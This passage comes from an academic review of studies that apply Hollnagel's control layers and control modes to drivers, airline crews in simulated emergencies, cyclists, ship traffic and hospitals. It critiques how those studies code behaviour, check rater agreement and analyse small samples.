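The time drivers take to resume control can also depend on the controls and the driving environment. In another part of the thesis, Eriksson matched 12 drivers of real automated cars with 12 simulator drivers of similar age. The median time to resume control was 3.08 seconds on the road and 4.56 in the simulator. The road drivers used a stalk beside the steering wheel and were more familiar with such systems, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touch screen. Eriksson attributed most of the gap to the driving environment, including the greater sense of risk on a real road, and thought the controls mattered less. None of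 these explanations requires a difference in control mode.

Response speed combined with other evidence is more likely to show whether a person was ready for an event or reacted by reflex. *The Dynamics of Stability and Flexibility* presents a computational model that explains people's performance under time pressure by how much attention they have available and how they control it. The model separates proactive control, which prepares for an event, from reactive control, which responds once it has happened. These two categories are broader than Hollnagel's four modes, but they capture a distinction that a single response time misses.

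An experiment could also make readiness and reflex produce different actions. Drivers would practise several take-overs in which the left lane was always free. In a later take-over, a car would be visible in that lane for ten seconds before the warning. A driver who had been following the traffic should brake or move right, while one relying on habit would probably steer left, perhaps just as quickly as before.

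## Coding layers and modes together: airline crews facing unexpected events

Airlines train pilots to say aloud much of what they are checking, deciding and doing, so a cockpit recording can reveal more of the reasoning behind an action than a response time does. Woltjer and colleagues used such recordings to code both control layers and control modes, aiming to describe how crews differ in handling surprises. They compared their descriptions with experts' scores for the same flights.

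The flights were part of Man4Gen, a European research project on how pilots regain control of highly automated airliners when something unexpected happens. Field, Woltjer and colleagues had given an early account of the work in *Experimental Investigation of Flight Crew Strategies in Handling Unexpected Events* (2015).

### The two flights

Working airline pilots flew in pairs in a research simulator in the Netherlands. In one experiment, 12 crews were bringing a Boeing 747 in to land after a long flight. A change in the wind and a loss of visibility forced them to abandon the landing and climb away (a go-around). The autopilot then stopped following the heading they had set, so they had to steer by hand. During the climb, birds hit the aircraft. Engine 1 failed, and engines 3 and 4 surged and stalled until the crew reduced thrust on those two. The crew could return to the runway at once,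 or first steady the aircraft and work out what was damaged.

In the other experiment, 10 crews took off from Amsterdam in an Airbus A330 while a line of thunderstorms moved towards the airport. About nine minutes later, a display warned them that the oil in engine 2 was getting too hot. Lightning then struck the aircraft. The thrust lever for engine 1 became faulty, and the autothrust, which adjusts engine power automatically, worked only in some settings. The experiment's designers had invented the autothrust fault, so no manual covered it. Each crew had to decide where to land. Amsterdam suited the airline better, but the weather there was getting worse and was already better at other airports, such as Brussels.

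Mohrmann and Field (2017) analysed this second scenario separately in *Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck*. They report that the crews had fuel for several hours and knew they could take as long as they needed. A crew that felt rushed therefore lacked subjectively available time more than actual time, although the storm limited how long Amsterdam would remain a safe choice.

*Final report of research methods and results* (Rankin, Ekström and colleagues, 2015) warns against comparing the two experiments' results, because the researchers looked for different things in each.

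### Sorting speech and actions into layers

Three raters began with the recordings of two 747 crews. Working independently, they used Hollnagel and Woods's general descriptions to assign the actions of the pilots and the automation to control layers. They then compared their choices and wrote a scheme for the cockpit. They tried versions with three and five layers before settling on four. They extended the scheme as they applied it to the other crews, and discussed the classification until all three agreed.

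For the A330 experiment, Woltjer and colleagues renamed the layers in terms closer to the language of aviation. The table lists both sets of names, with an example of each layer.

| Control layer | Name in the A330 experiment | What belongs there | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Goal setting | Choosing goals and weighing their risks | Considering a different airport |
| Monitoring | Planning | Working out where the aircraft will go and how | Looking up the weather in order to plan the route |
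| Regulating | Regulating (task execution) | Carrying out the plan and setting target values | Selecting a new heading on the autopilot |
| Tracking | Tracking (action execution) | Acting directly on the aircraft | Moving the thrust levers by hand |

Calling the monitoring layer "planning" also removes an ambiguity, because pilots monitor something at every layer. They watch sensor readings at the tracking layer, for instance, and at the regulating layer they check whether those readings match the plan. The scheme also covers the automation, so moving the control surfaces counts as tracking whether the autopilot or a pilot does it.

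As in driving, the right layer depends on purpose, so a coder can't assign one from the word "go-around" alone. A crew that discusses what would happen if it had to make another go-around with damaged engines is targeting. If it considers a go-around because it may not see the runway in time, it is monitoring, and if the instruments show that it needs one now, it is regulating.

In the A330 experiment, the researchers transcribed the recordings in ELAN, a program that let them mark when each remark began and ended and assign it to a layer. They also sorted the activities into twelve types, such as engine management and planning the flight path. With these types, they could distinguish between two crews with equally busy planning layers if one was planning a route and the other was discussing an engine.

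The raters reached full agreement by discussion, a method called consensus coding. It helps catch careless mistakes and expose vague definitions, but it doesn't show how often the raters agreed before they talked, or whether one of them tended to win the arguments. Only one of the three raters had a background in aeronautical engineering, so the other two may reasonably have deferred to that person on technical points. A new coder with only the written scheme might classify the same flight differently.

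Woltjer and colleagues did not report how well the raters agreed before the discussions. Another group in the project coded the pilots' communication and, according to Rankin and colleagues, found almost perfect agreement between its raters, so measuring agreement was feasible. That result doesn't show that the layers can be coded as reliably, because recognising a question or an instruction is easier than working out which goal an action serves.

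### Modes and expert scores on the 747

Two of the three raters also assigned control modes, using every COCOM parameter except the number of goals. They assigned modes separately for managing the engines after the bird strike and for flying the second approach.

Industry experts had meanwhile given each crew an expert performance score, the percentage of expected actions it carried out. The seven actions for the engines included reducing thrust on the surging engines and running the engine failure checklist. The eight for the approach included getting runway and weather information and not landing with a tailwind. Actions counted equally, so each was worth 14 percentage points for the engines and 12.5 for the approach.

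Woltjer and colleagues analysed nine of the 12 crews, five that scored towards the lower end and four towards the higher end. A mode in brackets in the table is a secondary tendency.

| Crew | Engines: control mode | Score | Second approach: control mode | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tactical | 57% | Tactical | 63% |
| 2 | Opportunistic (tactical) | 29% | Opportunistic (tactical) | 63% |
| 4 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 43% | Opportunistic (scrambled) | 0% |
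| 5 | Scrambled/opportunistic | 29% | Tactical (opportunistic) | 38% |
| 6 | Tactical/strategic | 71% | Strategic/tactical | 75% |
| 8 | Opportunistic | 57% | Tactical (opportunistic) | 50% |
| 10 | Strategic (tactical) | 57% | Strategic, then tactical | 75% |
| 11 | Opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, then strategic | 75% |
| 12 | (Opportunistic), then scrambled | 14% | Scrambled (opportunistic) | 13% |

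Crews 6 and 12 show the contrast most clearly. Crew 6 evaluated the engines, acted, evaluated again, acted again and then summed up the situation. It gave itself enough time to do this. On the approach, it double-checked its decisions and followed them through from one layer to the next. Crew 12 acted on the engines immediately, with little evaluation. It had just enough time until it turned early towards the runway, and too little after that. On the approach, its pilots acted without first evaluating the situation and did not discuss the information they had.

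Crew 12 created its own shortage of time, which fits COCOM well. A hurried decision shortened the flight, which left less time for the next decision. By contrast, the raters noted that crews 1, 6 and 10 had created time for themselves with the engines, and these three crews had the highest modes for that activity.

The two crews also used the autopilot differently, but this difference is less informative than it looks. Crew 6 switched the autopilot back on during the second approach to reduce workload, then checked how well it was working. Crew 12 switched it off when the heading fault appeared and never reconsidered. But crew 6 had turned the autopilot off before the fault occurred, so it had not seen the autopilot fail and had less reason to distrust it. Crew 10 also left the autopilot off, and its control was among the most strategic in the study.

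### Crews that fit poorly

Crews 1, 8 and 10 all scored 57% for the engines, but crew 1 was in the tactical mode, crew 8 in the opportunistic mode and crew 10 mostly in the strategic mode. Crew 2 was in the same mode for both activities but scored 29% on one and 63% on the other. On the approach, crew 4 carried out none of the expected actions but had a slightly higher mode than crew 12. Woltjer and colleagues list several such outliers and say that the detailed descriptions may explain them.

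The researchers coded Crew 11 as opportunistic with the engines and as moving from tactical to strategic control on the approach, although the two activities largely overlapped. Both labels may be right, because pilots can react to one engine alarm after another and still plan a sensible route. If so, the mode belongs to an activity, not just to a period of time, and a crew can be in two modes at once. Coding the whole flight after the bird strike as one activity would have forced the researchers to choose a single label or something in between.

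### Why there are no statistics

Woltjer and colleagues converted the modes to numbers to plot them against the expert scores, but chose not to run a statistical test because the steps between modes may be unequal. The points in the expert score may be unequal too, since forgetting a checklist may matter more than failing to announce a surge. They asked readers to treat the graph only as a picture. However, they also drew curved trend lines on it, which is inconsistent with that advice because each curve has four adjustable values and only nine crews to fit.

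Comparing ranks doesn't require equal steps. Nine crews make 36 pairs. Leaving out ties, the crew with the higher mode also had the higher score in 24 of 28 pairs for the engines and in 28 of 31 for the approach. The relationship between mode and score is strong among these nine crews.

The match between control modes and scores would probably be weaker among all 12 crews. Woltjer and colleagues left out crews with middling scores, partly to save time and partly to cover the widest range of performance, and those are the crews whose modes and scores are most likely to disagree. The choice also means that someone on the team knew the scores before the raters assigned the modes, and they do not say whether the raters knew them too. A rater who knew that crew 12 was near the bottom might have been more inclined to see its actions as random.

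A more basic difficulty is that the modes and the scores partly measure the same behaviour. Woltjer and colleagues regard the two analyses as independent and take the match between them as evidence of validity. But the expected actions for the approach included reviewing the aircraft's state and options, checking how well it could be controlled, and holding a briefing. A crew that did these things would earn points from the experts and also give the raters reason to record a detailed evaluation and actions based on plans, so some agreement was inevitable.

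Talking may have had a similar effect. Several of the expected actions consisted of saying something, such as announcing an engine surge or discussing how to manage the aircraft's speed and height. The raters also relied heavily on what they heard. In the same set of experiments, Rankin and colleagues found that the pilot who was not flying shared their understanding of the situation about twice as often in the higher-scoring half of the crews. Talking may well help a crew fly better, but a quiet crew that thought ahead would lose points with the experts and look less strategic to the raters, as the silent teams may have in the gas network experiment.

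### Counting activities on the A330

For the A330, Woltjer and colleagues published the number of activities on each layer for nine of the ten crews. Longer flights contain more activities on every layer, so the researchers compared crews by dividing the goal-setting and regulating counts by the planning count. The table shows these ratios, recalculated from the published counts. It also shows each crew's anticipation score, which is how many of six expected actions related to thinking ahead the crew carried out.

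| Crew | Anticipation score | Tracking | Regulating | Planning | Goal setting | Goal setting per planning activity | Regulating per planning activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 14 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 108 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 33 | 6 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 101 | 5 | 7 | 14 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 102 | 4 | 5 | 28 | 36 | 7 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 104 | 3 | 18 | 79 | 93 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
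| 109 | 3 | 8 | 17 | 19 | 5 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| 103 | 2 | 25 | 31 | 47 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| 107 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 110 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 19 | 5 | 0.26 | 0.63 |

Woltjer and colleagues saw a tendency for higher-scoring crews to set goals more and regulate less, relative to how much they planned. The data give some support to the finding about goals. The four crews with high anticipation scores average 0.25 goal-setting activities per planning activity, and the other five average 0.16. But two of those five, crews 109 and 110, have higher ratios than every high-scoring crew except crew 106. If the nine ratios were randomly divided into a group of four and a group of five, the group of four would have an average at least this much higher in 12 of the 126 possible divisions, or nearly 10% of the time.

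The part about regulating has less support. The averages are close, 0.60 for the high group and 0.66 for the low group, and low-scoring crew 107 has the lowest ratio of all. The sample is so small that removing this one crew would raise the low group's average to 0.76.

Small counts also make the ratios fragile. Most crews had only about five goal-setting activities, so splitting one long discussion about airports into two would raise crew 107's ratio from 0.10 to 0.15. By contrast, crew 104 had 200 activities in total, partly because it tried twice to land at Amsterdam before going to Brussels.

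### Short-term and long-term planning

Counting over the whole flight mixes crews that were at different stages, so Woltjer and colleagues also compared two five-minute periods. One began when the crew decided to cancel the flight, and the other ended when the crew decided where to land. They grouped the crews by landing site and reported what percentage of activities were actions, such as lowering the landing gear, and what percentage were planning. The numbers below are derived from those percentages.

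| Period | Landed at | Actions | Planning activities | Actions as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes after cancelling the flight | Amsterdam | 13 | 14 | 48% |
| Five minutes after cancelling the flight | Brussels | 4 | 13 | 24% |
| Five minutes before choosing where to land | Amsterdam | 18 | 29 | 38% |
| Five minutes before choosing where to land | Brussels | 3 | 23 | 12% |

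Just after cancelling the flight, the Amsterdam and Brussels crews planned almost equally often. Planning made up a larger percentage of the Brussels crews' activities because the Amsterdam crews did more non-planning activities. Between the two periods, the Amsterdam crews planned much more, with 90 planning activities against the Brussels crews' 23. A lack of planning therefore does not explain the difference between the groups.

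This led the researchers to ask what the crews were planning, so they further divided the activities on the two upper layers into short-term and long-term planning. Short-term planning concerned the present or near future, such as how to continue the descent. Long-term planning concerned matters further ahead, such as which airport to use or the weather there. When the researchers plotted the two kinds of planning over time, they found no clear pattern. They then read each crew's decisions more closely, with the crews grouped by anticipation score, and identified two patterns in each group.

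The high-scoring crews gathered information early and assessed how it would affect the rest of the flight. They differed mainly in how they moved between short-term and long-term planning. Some low-scoring crews got stuck on immediate matters, such as the engines, the descent and nearby storms. They discussed where to land only when they were close to Amsterdam, where the bad weather surprised them. Other low-scoring crews decided quickly, with little information beyond the weather at Amsterdam and without considering anywhere else.

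These descriptions are plausible, and they explain the puzzle of the 90 planning activities. A crew can plan constantly and never look more than a few minutes ahead. The four original layers do not capture this well, because plans for the next turn and for the next hour can both belong to the planning layer. Woltjer and colleagues concluded that the new division produced more meaningful results than the original layers.

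However, the link between these patterns and the scores partly results from how they were measured. One of the six anticipation items was not landing at Amsterdam. Without that item, crew 102, from the high group, and crew 109, from the low group, both score three out of five, and the gap between the groups disappears. Another item was collecting information about the weather at nearby airports, which is almost the same as the researchers' example of long-term planning.

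The researchers changed the number of layers, renamed them, added activity types, chose two periods to compare, and split the planning in a new way after seeing the earlier results. They openly describe this as refining the method, which is reasonable in exploratory research. But if researchers revise a scheme until it separates good crews from bad ones, that separation can't also count as a test of the scheme. To test it, they would need to apply it unchanged to new crews.

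### Whether good crews move between layers

Woltjer and colleagues mainly conclude that crews do better when they move frequently and regularly between layers. On a well-run flight, the pilots turn a plan into a task and the task into an action on the controls, then return to the plan in light of what they see on their instruments. When necessary, they also reconsider the goal. Struggling crews get stuck in some layers. Crew 5 stayed near the top, discussing the engines at length without reaching decisions, while several A330 crews stayed lower down and did not stop to ask where they should land.

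Movement between layers is an attractive indicator because it draws on ECOM's central idea that the layers affect one another, and it doesn't assume that high layers are better than low ones. Crews could also practise moving between layers.

The activity counts can't test it, however, because they don't show the order of the activities. Suppose two crews each have five activities on every layer. One goes from goal to plan to task to action five times, while the other discusses all its goals first and moves the controls only at the end. Their counts and ratios would be identical. Stanton and colleagues counted every move from one control mode to another, but Woltjer and colleagues published no such counts for moves between layers.

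Even a table of moves might mislead, because two pilots who share the work will often be active on different layers within the same few seconds. If the captain talks about Brussels while the first officer adjusts the thrust, a coder would record a move from goal setting to tracking, although neither activity influenced the other. Coders would have to follow each topic separately. For example, they would note whether each concern a pilot raised about an engine led to a change of plan, and whether the crew carried out each change of plan.

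The findings about layers and modes are also not independent. The same raters worked on both, and for the 747 they first gave each crew's pattern across the layers a title, such as "Discussion and inaction". They then judged time, evaluation and choice of action, and derived the mode from those judgements. A crew that evaluates, acts and then evaluates again will naturally look tactical or strategic. So if both results agree with the expert scores, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

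Mohrmann and Field provide a partial check using a different coding scheme. They studied 14 crews who flew the A330 scenario or a near-identical one in an Airbus A320, and estimated how long each crew spent on six phases of problem-solving. Crews that spent more time on short-term planning tended to score lower on managing the route (Kendall's tau = −0.63, p = 0.004). Tau compares crews in pairs, as in the calculation for the 747, and ranges from −1 to 1. Crews that cycled more between identifying the problem, acting on it and planning for the long term tended to score higher on managing the route (tau = 0.48, p = 0.028).

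Both results are in the same direction as the four patterns. But Mohrmann and Field tested many combinations of behaviour and score, and none of the links remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Their study also came from the same experiment, so it is not a replication.

Their paper also reports that 11 of those 14 crews had received a few hours of training in a new strategy, which was to steady the aircraft first and then cycle through understanding the problem, acting and planning ahead. Woltjer and colleagues leave this out. Only six of the 17 crews originally in the experiment were untrained, so if those 17 included all ten A330 crews, at least four of the ten had learned the strategy. Some of the differences that look like the crews' own ways of coping could therefore reflect who had been taught to move between immediate and longer-term concerns. The effect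 may have been small, since Mohrmann and Field found little sign that the training alone changed behaviour as they had intended.

### The case for describing crews instead of scoring them

Woltjer and colleagues argue that a rich description of a flight is more useful than a count of expected actions. A count shows whether the crew did what experts imagined a good crew would do, but it doesn't explain why the crew did something else. A description across the layers can show which goal or plan an action came from and what followed from it. The researchers recommend this kind of analysis both for research and for assessing airline crews at work.

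Crews 109 and 106 received the same credit for collecting information about the weather at nearby airports, although only crew 106's request informed a real choice. According to Rankin and colleagues, crew 109 asked about the weather at the alternate airport but never discussed landing there. It spent most of its effort on the engines and the next stretch of the route, and finally decided that conditions at Amsterdam were within its limits. Crew 106 spent a short time managing the engines and then compared places to land.

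Interviews after the flight gave direct evidence of how much time the pilots felt they had, which neither the score nor the recording could show. The raters of the 747 crews had to infer this from behaviour. Crew 106 felt that it had had ample time and could have flown around for much longer. Crew 109 was less confident, because it did not know how long engine 2 would keep running. The project also asked pilots to rate how much in control they and their colleague had been. Comparing those ratings with the raters' labels would show whether a crew that looked scrambled to the raters had felt that way itself.

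Descriptions have a weakness too, because a skilled analyst can nearly always find one that fits the outcome. If crew 12 had landed well, its quick action on the engines might have looked decisive. A count of actions is cruder but harder to fit to the outcome, because experts list the actions in advance. Scoring them still takes judgement. For the A330 scenario, Mohrmann and Field report that Mohrmann marked the actions from video and an airline instructor checked the marks.

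Woltjer and colleagues also rely on the scores they criticise. Lacking any other measure of performance, they use agreement with the experts' scores to support the validity of their modes and layers. But if a description is better than a score, its advantage should appear where the two disagree, so agreement can't show it. Crew 10's handling of the engines is a good example of such a disagreement. Either its control was strategic and the experts' list missed what it did well, or the raters were too generous. The simulator recorded data that could help decide between these explanations, such as how long the damaged engines kept surging before each crew reduced the thrust.

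## Verbal reports and field observation: drivers, ships and hospitals

Airline pilots brief each other as they work, but people driving alone usually say nothing about their plans. Researchers studying control layers in driving therefore have to infer a driver's purpose from movements and glances, or get the driver to talk.

### Observing each layer of driving

Hollnagel and colleagues described the kind of control each layer involves, which largely determines what a researcher can record. In tracking, which works by feedback, the driver corrects the car when it drifts, and sensors can pick up both the drift and the correction. Targeting works by feedforward, and drivers judge their progress towards the destination only loosely. That judgement may be prompted by a landmark or by a sudden uneasy feeling about where they are, and sensors in the car can't record the feeling.

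In the table, the middle columns come from the 2003 paper and the last is an inference from it.

| Control layer | Kind of control | Scope for automation in 2003 | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Feedforward | Low | Interview before the trip, remarks about changing the destination |
| Monitoring | Feedback and feedforward | Low | Glances at signs, gauges and side roads, remarks about the route |
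| Regulating | Mostly feedback, some anticipation | Medium | Video of manoeuvres, the point where braking begins |
| Tracking | Feedback | High | Steering, speed and lane position |

The third column is out of date because drivers now rely on satellite navigation for much of their route-following. A driver who never looks at a road sign may be lost or may be relying on the navigation system. If the joint cognitive system is the driver and the car together, monitoring is under control in the second case, but researchers can't distinguish the two cases from a recording of the driver's eyes.

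The Saab project also used the model to propose indicators of lost control. The researchers used a list of possible deviations, taken from established methods of risk analysis, and graded each one as mild, serious or severe. The paper does not list the indicators. On the airport trip, a brief drift over the lane marking might be a mild deviation in tracking, and missing the exit a serious one in monitoring. These grades measure how far control in a layer has deviated, while control modes describe how the driver chose what to do. A driver with a good plan could still have a serious deviation in monitoring if a lorry hid the exit.

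### The same people driving and cycling

In *Trade-offs in traffic*, Nygårdhs, Kircher and Johansson (2020) applied the control layers to cycling and driving on real roads. They recruited 23 people in Linköping, Sweden, 12 who mainly drove and 11 who mainly cycled. Everyone cycled a route of about 5 km and also drove it, continuing further by car for a total of about 12 km. Participants wore eye trackers, cameras filmed the traffic, and the researchers told participants to behave as if they were not in a study.

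The researchers expected people's main role to affect how they behaved in both. They chose an observable behaviour for each layer in advance:

| Control layer | Behaviour observed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Stopping at a stop sign | When cycling, no significant difference between people who mainly cycled and people who mainly drove |
| Regulating | Where cyclists stopped pedalling before the sign; whether drivers turning right looked for cyclists and gave way | No significant difference in pedalling; all but one driver looked, and all ten who met someone gave way |
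| Monitoring | Looking into a side road on the right | Depended on the junction and the current role |
| Tracking | How often the gaze moved, and where it went | Depended on how complex the traffic was |

The monitoring result is the most convincing. At one junction, cars on the main road had priority, but the rules for cyclists on the path beside it were unclear. Of the 19 people in the analysis, 17 looked into the side road when cycling and 9 when driving. Eight people looked only when cycling and nobody looked only when driving (p = 0.008). At another junction, where cars and bicycles shared the road and both had to give way to traffic from the right, 14 of 17 people looked in both roles. The researchers compared each person's cycling with their own driving, so a general habit of looking around can't explain the difference. People seem to have checked the side road when their current role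 required it.

This result does not depend on ECOM. The layers helped the researchers decide what to look for, but they did not test whether each behaviour belongs to its assigned layer, and some of the assignments are debatable. They assigned a glance into a side road to monitoring and a glance over the shoulder for a cyclist to regulating, although both are checks for other road users. They also assigned quick glances to tracking. In the 2003 model, watching for hazards is part of monitoring, so the gaze results describe that layer, and the car's speed recordings would have been better evidence about tracking.

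Stopping at the stop sign is even harder to assign to a control layer. Nygårdhs and colleagues treated it as targeting because obeying rules can be a strategic decision. A cyclist who rolls through may have decided years ago to ignore stop signs on empty streets, or may have intended to stop and then seen a gap. The second case sounds more like regulating, but both would look the same on video.

A trained coder measured complexity by watching the recordings and estimating how long a person in that situation could close their eyes, from over three seconds (level 0) to not at all (level 3). Gaze moved about 0.5 times a second at level 1, 1.1 times at level 2 and 0.9 times at level 3. The researchers had also predicted that people would go longer without looking at their usual targets in complex traffic, but the longest such period was shorter at the higher levels, averaging 3.8 seconds at level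 2 and 4.4 seconds at level 3, compared with 9.3 seconds at level 1.

One person coded complexity throughout, so rater agreement can't be calculated. If that coder could see how much the driver was looking around, this may have influenced the complexity ratings, which were supposed to explain that behaviour. A second coder who saw only the view of the road could rule this out.

Glances also don't show a person's purpose. Some cyclists who had waited at a red light set off without looking over their shoulder for turning cars. Nygårdhs and colleagues offered two explanations: the cyclists may already have known what was behind them, from hearing or peripheral vision, or they may have wanted to look confident so that drivers would yield. Only the cyclists could say which explanation was right. An experimenter stopped them three times along the route to ask whether anything special had happened,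 and could also have asked about the shoulder check, though that might have made them check more carefully at the next junction.

### When other drivers are part of the situation

Even a full account from one driver may leave out what made an action sensible. Renner and Johansson argued in 2006 that studying a single driver reveals only a limited amount about how people coordinate in traffic. *Three Player Interactions in Urban Settings* (Nathanael and Papakostopoulos, 2023) reports that Renner and Johansson proposed a model based on how well road users can predict one another's attitudes and actions. The model drew on psychologist Herbert Clark's idea of joint activity, in which people coordinate by relying on shared knowledge.

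Nathanael and Papakostopoulos's own study shows how much this can change an observer's judgement. They filmed a junction in Athens for 986 minutes and picked out 153 episodes in which a vehicle on the street with the stop sign went ahead of one that had priority. In 126 of them (82%), a third road user had already held up the vehicle with priority. For example, a car stops for pedestrians with a pushchair, and a driver on the side street uses the pause to cross.

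An observer who watched only the crossing driver would record a broken rule and might call it opportunistic control. An observer who also saw the pedestrians would see that the driver had predicted that the other car would not move. The crossing is still opportunistic in the everyday sense, but it takes some anticipation, which COCOM associates with the higher control modes.

Two analysts interpreted these episodes together and dropped five borderline cases on which they disagreed. As with the consensus coding of the cockpit recordings, this doesn't show how often they would have agreed if they had worked separately. Nathanael and Papakostopoulos acknowledge that an outside observer can never be certain of a driver's motives. They treated a third road user as the main cause whenever that person visibly affected the traffic on the main street. This rule makes the coding more consistent, but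 some of the drivers may have intended to run the stop sign anyway.

### Asking people to think aloud

Think-aloud is the most direct way to learn people's purposes. They say whatever comes to mind while doing a task, and the researcher records and codes it. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who set out the theory behind the method in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), held that people can report the thoughts passing through their attention without changing the course of those thoughts, provided nobody asks them to explain anything. For example, a driver might say, "There's a queue, I'll take the next exit." If the researcher asks why, the driver has to compose an explanation, which may bring in considerations the driver never had.

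Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, comparing people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (r = −0.03, or less than 0.1% of the variation), but asking people to describe or explain their thoughts improved it. All forms of speaking tended to make tasks take longer.

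The extra time is a more serious problem for COCOM than for most research, because available time is one of the main things that determine the control mode. In the invented take-over with a seven-second warning, the driver needed 6.5 seconds to look, choose and act. If talking lengthened this by a tenth, the driver would need 7.15 seconds and would run out of time. A driver approaching a closed lane can't take extra time to finish a sentence, as someone solving a puzzle can. An average effect near zero across many tasks is therefore weak evidence that talking has little effect in emergencies. To test that, a researcher would need a silent comparison group in the same scenario.

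Repeatedly asking drivers for their reasons may also lead them to compare options they would otherwise have ignored. The researcher may then record tactical control that the questions helped to produce.

Researchers can avoid both effects by asking for reports after the task, but the reports then depend on memory. Ericsson and Simon thought such reports could be fairly complete for tasks lasting a few seconds, if people gave them at once. After a half-hour drive, people remember selected moments and fill the gaps by guessing what they were thinking. Knowing the outcome can also bias their accounts, as it may have biased the airline students' ratings.

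Drivers can think aloud on real roads or in a simulator. Revell, Richardson and colleagues had six UK drivers think aloud on real roads in a semi-autonomous car, recorded them on video and audio, and analysed the results using Neisser's perceptual cycle. Hollnagel based COCOM on this cycle, so the method could be adapted to control modes. Karlsson and Johansson (2024), in *Understanding Drivers’ Interaction With Traffic Environments*, showed eight people a recorded drive in a simple simulator, paused it at six chosen situations, and encouraged them to think aloud throughout.

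Talking can't disturb the driving when people comment on a paused recording, and their answers are easier to compare because everyone comments on the same six moments. But the viewers had no car to control and no deadline to meet, which removes most of what a control mode consists of. Their comments can show how people interpret a junction, but not whether they would have felt they had enough time to cross it.

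### Why talk favours the upper layers

If people can report only what they are attending to, they will say little about tracking, which needs no attention. A driver might say "I'm looking for the airport sign" or "I'll get past this lorry first", but hardly anyone says "I'm turning the wheel two degrees left." So a driver who makes thirty remarks about the route and none about steering hasn't necessarily neglected the steering.

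Counting remarks by layer would therefore be misleading, particularly when comparing beginners with experts. A learner talks about the clutch and the distance to the kerb. As controlling these becomes automatic, the learner stops mentioning them, and remarks about traffic and route make up a larger share of the total, even if the person thinks about the route no more than before.

Silence also makes control modes harder to code. Ericsson and Simon noted that people tend to stop talking when a task takes up all their attention. In a car, this could happen just as control is slipping towards scrambled, which would leave the transcript emptiest for the period that matters most. Skipping silent periods would make the drive look more orderly than it was, but labelling them all scrambled would misjudge a driver who was merely concentrating. Steering and speed data from the same seconds could help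 to distinguish scrambled control from concentration.

The gas network, fire command and cockpit researchers avoided think-aloud by studying teams, whose work already required them to talk. Natural conversation doesn't add a task, but team members talk to inform each other, so they leave out what the others already know. Two pilots who have flown together for years may say much less than strangers would. The fire command and cockpit researchers supplemented the recordings with questionnaires or interviews afterwards. The students repairing airline schedules worked alone and gave ratings instead. Think-aloud would have suited that task fairly well, since a student comparing repairs has a lot to say and isn't controlling an aircraft at the same time.

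### Ships and hospitals

Researchers in cognitive systems engineering recommend studying joint cognitive systems in their ordinary surroundings. Woltjer and colleagues list several dozen works that have applied Hollnagel's two models, including work on maritime traffic management by Praetorius and Hollnagel (2014) and by van Westrenen and Praetorius (2014), and a study of patient flow in hospitals by Hybinette and colleagues (2023). Studying ships and hospitals this way requires extending the definitions of the layers, which Hollnagel and colleagues had worked out for one driver in one car.

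An observer first has to decide whose control layer to code. In many busy waterways, operators on shore follow ships by radar and advise them by radio, while each crew steers its own ship. If an operator suggests that a tanker slow down to let a ferry pass, this looks like regulating from the shore station, because it carries out a plan for the traffic as a whole. On the tanker's bridge, the same message may disrupt the planned arrival time, which belongs to monitoring or even targeting. The coding therefore depends on whether the observer defines the joint cognitive system as the tanker, the shore station or all the traffic in the channel. An observer who sits only in the shore station will also see no steering, and could wrongly conclude that nothing is happening at the tracking layer.

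The long timescales of hospital work make some layers of control hard to observe. A driver's targeting takes minutes and tracking less than a second, but managing patient flow means matching patients to beds and staff over hours or days. A coordinator who moves one patient to free a bed may be carrying out a plan made that morning, under a target that managers set months earlier. A researcher who shadows the coordinator for a shift would see plenty of regulating and perhaps no targeting. Interviews with the managers would fill the gap, but the researcher would then be using different kinds of evidence for different layers, and a hospital might seem weak at targeting only because too few managers were interviewed.

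The season probably affects hospital wards, as it did the energy control rooms, so researchers comparing two wards would need to record how many patients were waiting and how many beds were free.

Checking the coding is harder in the field than in a simulator. If the observer works from written notes, a second coder can assign layers independently from the same notes, but this tests only whether the two interpret the notes the same way. It can't detect events missing from the notes, such as a telephone call that the observer missed while watching someone else. To detect those, two observers would have to take separate notes in at least some of the sessions, which is expensive and may crowd a small control room or ward.

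### Plotting people and machines against time

Field notes and transcripts also make it hard to see how a machine's contribution fits with a person's. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and autonomous, automated, and manual control systems*, developed the Joint Control Framework for this purpose. An analyst first decides which processes and which people or machines to include, then works out the levels at which they interact, and finally plots each interaction on a chart called a score. Like a musical score, it has parallel lines, with time running from left to right. Each of its six lines stands for a level:

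| Level | What it concerns | Nearest control layer |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | None |
| 5. Effects | Overall goals | Targeting |
| 4. Values | Priorities and trade-offs | Targeting |
| 3. Generic | General plans and procedures | Monitoring |
| 2. Implementations | Fitting a plan to the present case | Regulating |
| 1. Physical | Particular objects and actions on them | Tracking |

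The analyst marks three kinds of point on these lines. A perception point is where someone can receive information, a decision point is where they can decide what to do, and an action point is where they can affect the process. A point's level depends on what the information or action is about. If an operator uses a lever to set how the automation balances noise against delay, the analyst plots that action at level 4, even though the lever is a physical object.

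One of Lundberg and Johansson's examples is a landing clearance in a simulated air traffic control tower. The controller goes through three steps, shown here with the level of each point in brackets:

| Step | Perception | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar check | Aircraft's position and call sign (1) | It is ready to land (6) | None |
| Wind check | Wind reading (1) | The wind fits the plan for the landing (3) | Tells the pilot the wind (1) |
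| Runway check | Several looks along the runway (1) | The runway is clear (2), so the aircraft can land (6) | Gives permission to proceed (3) and names the runway (1) |

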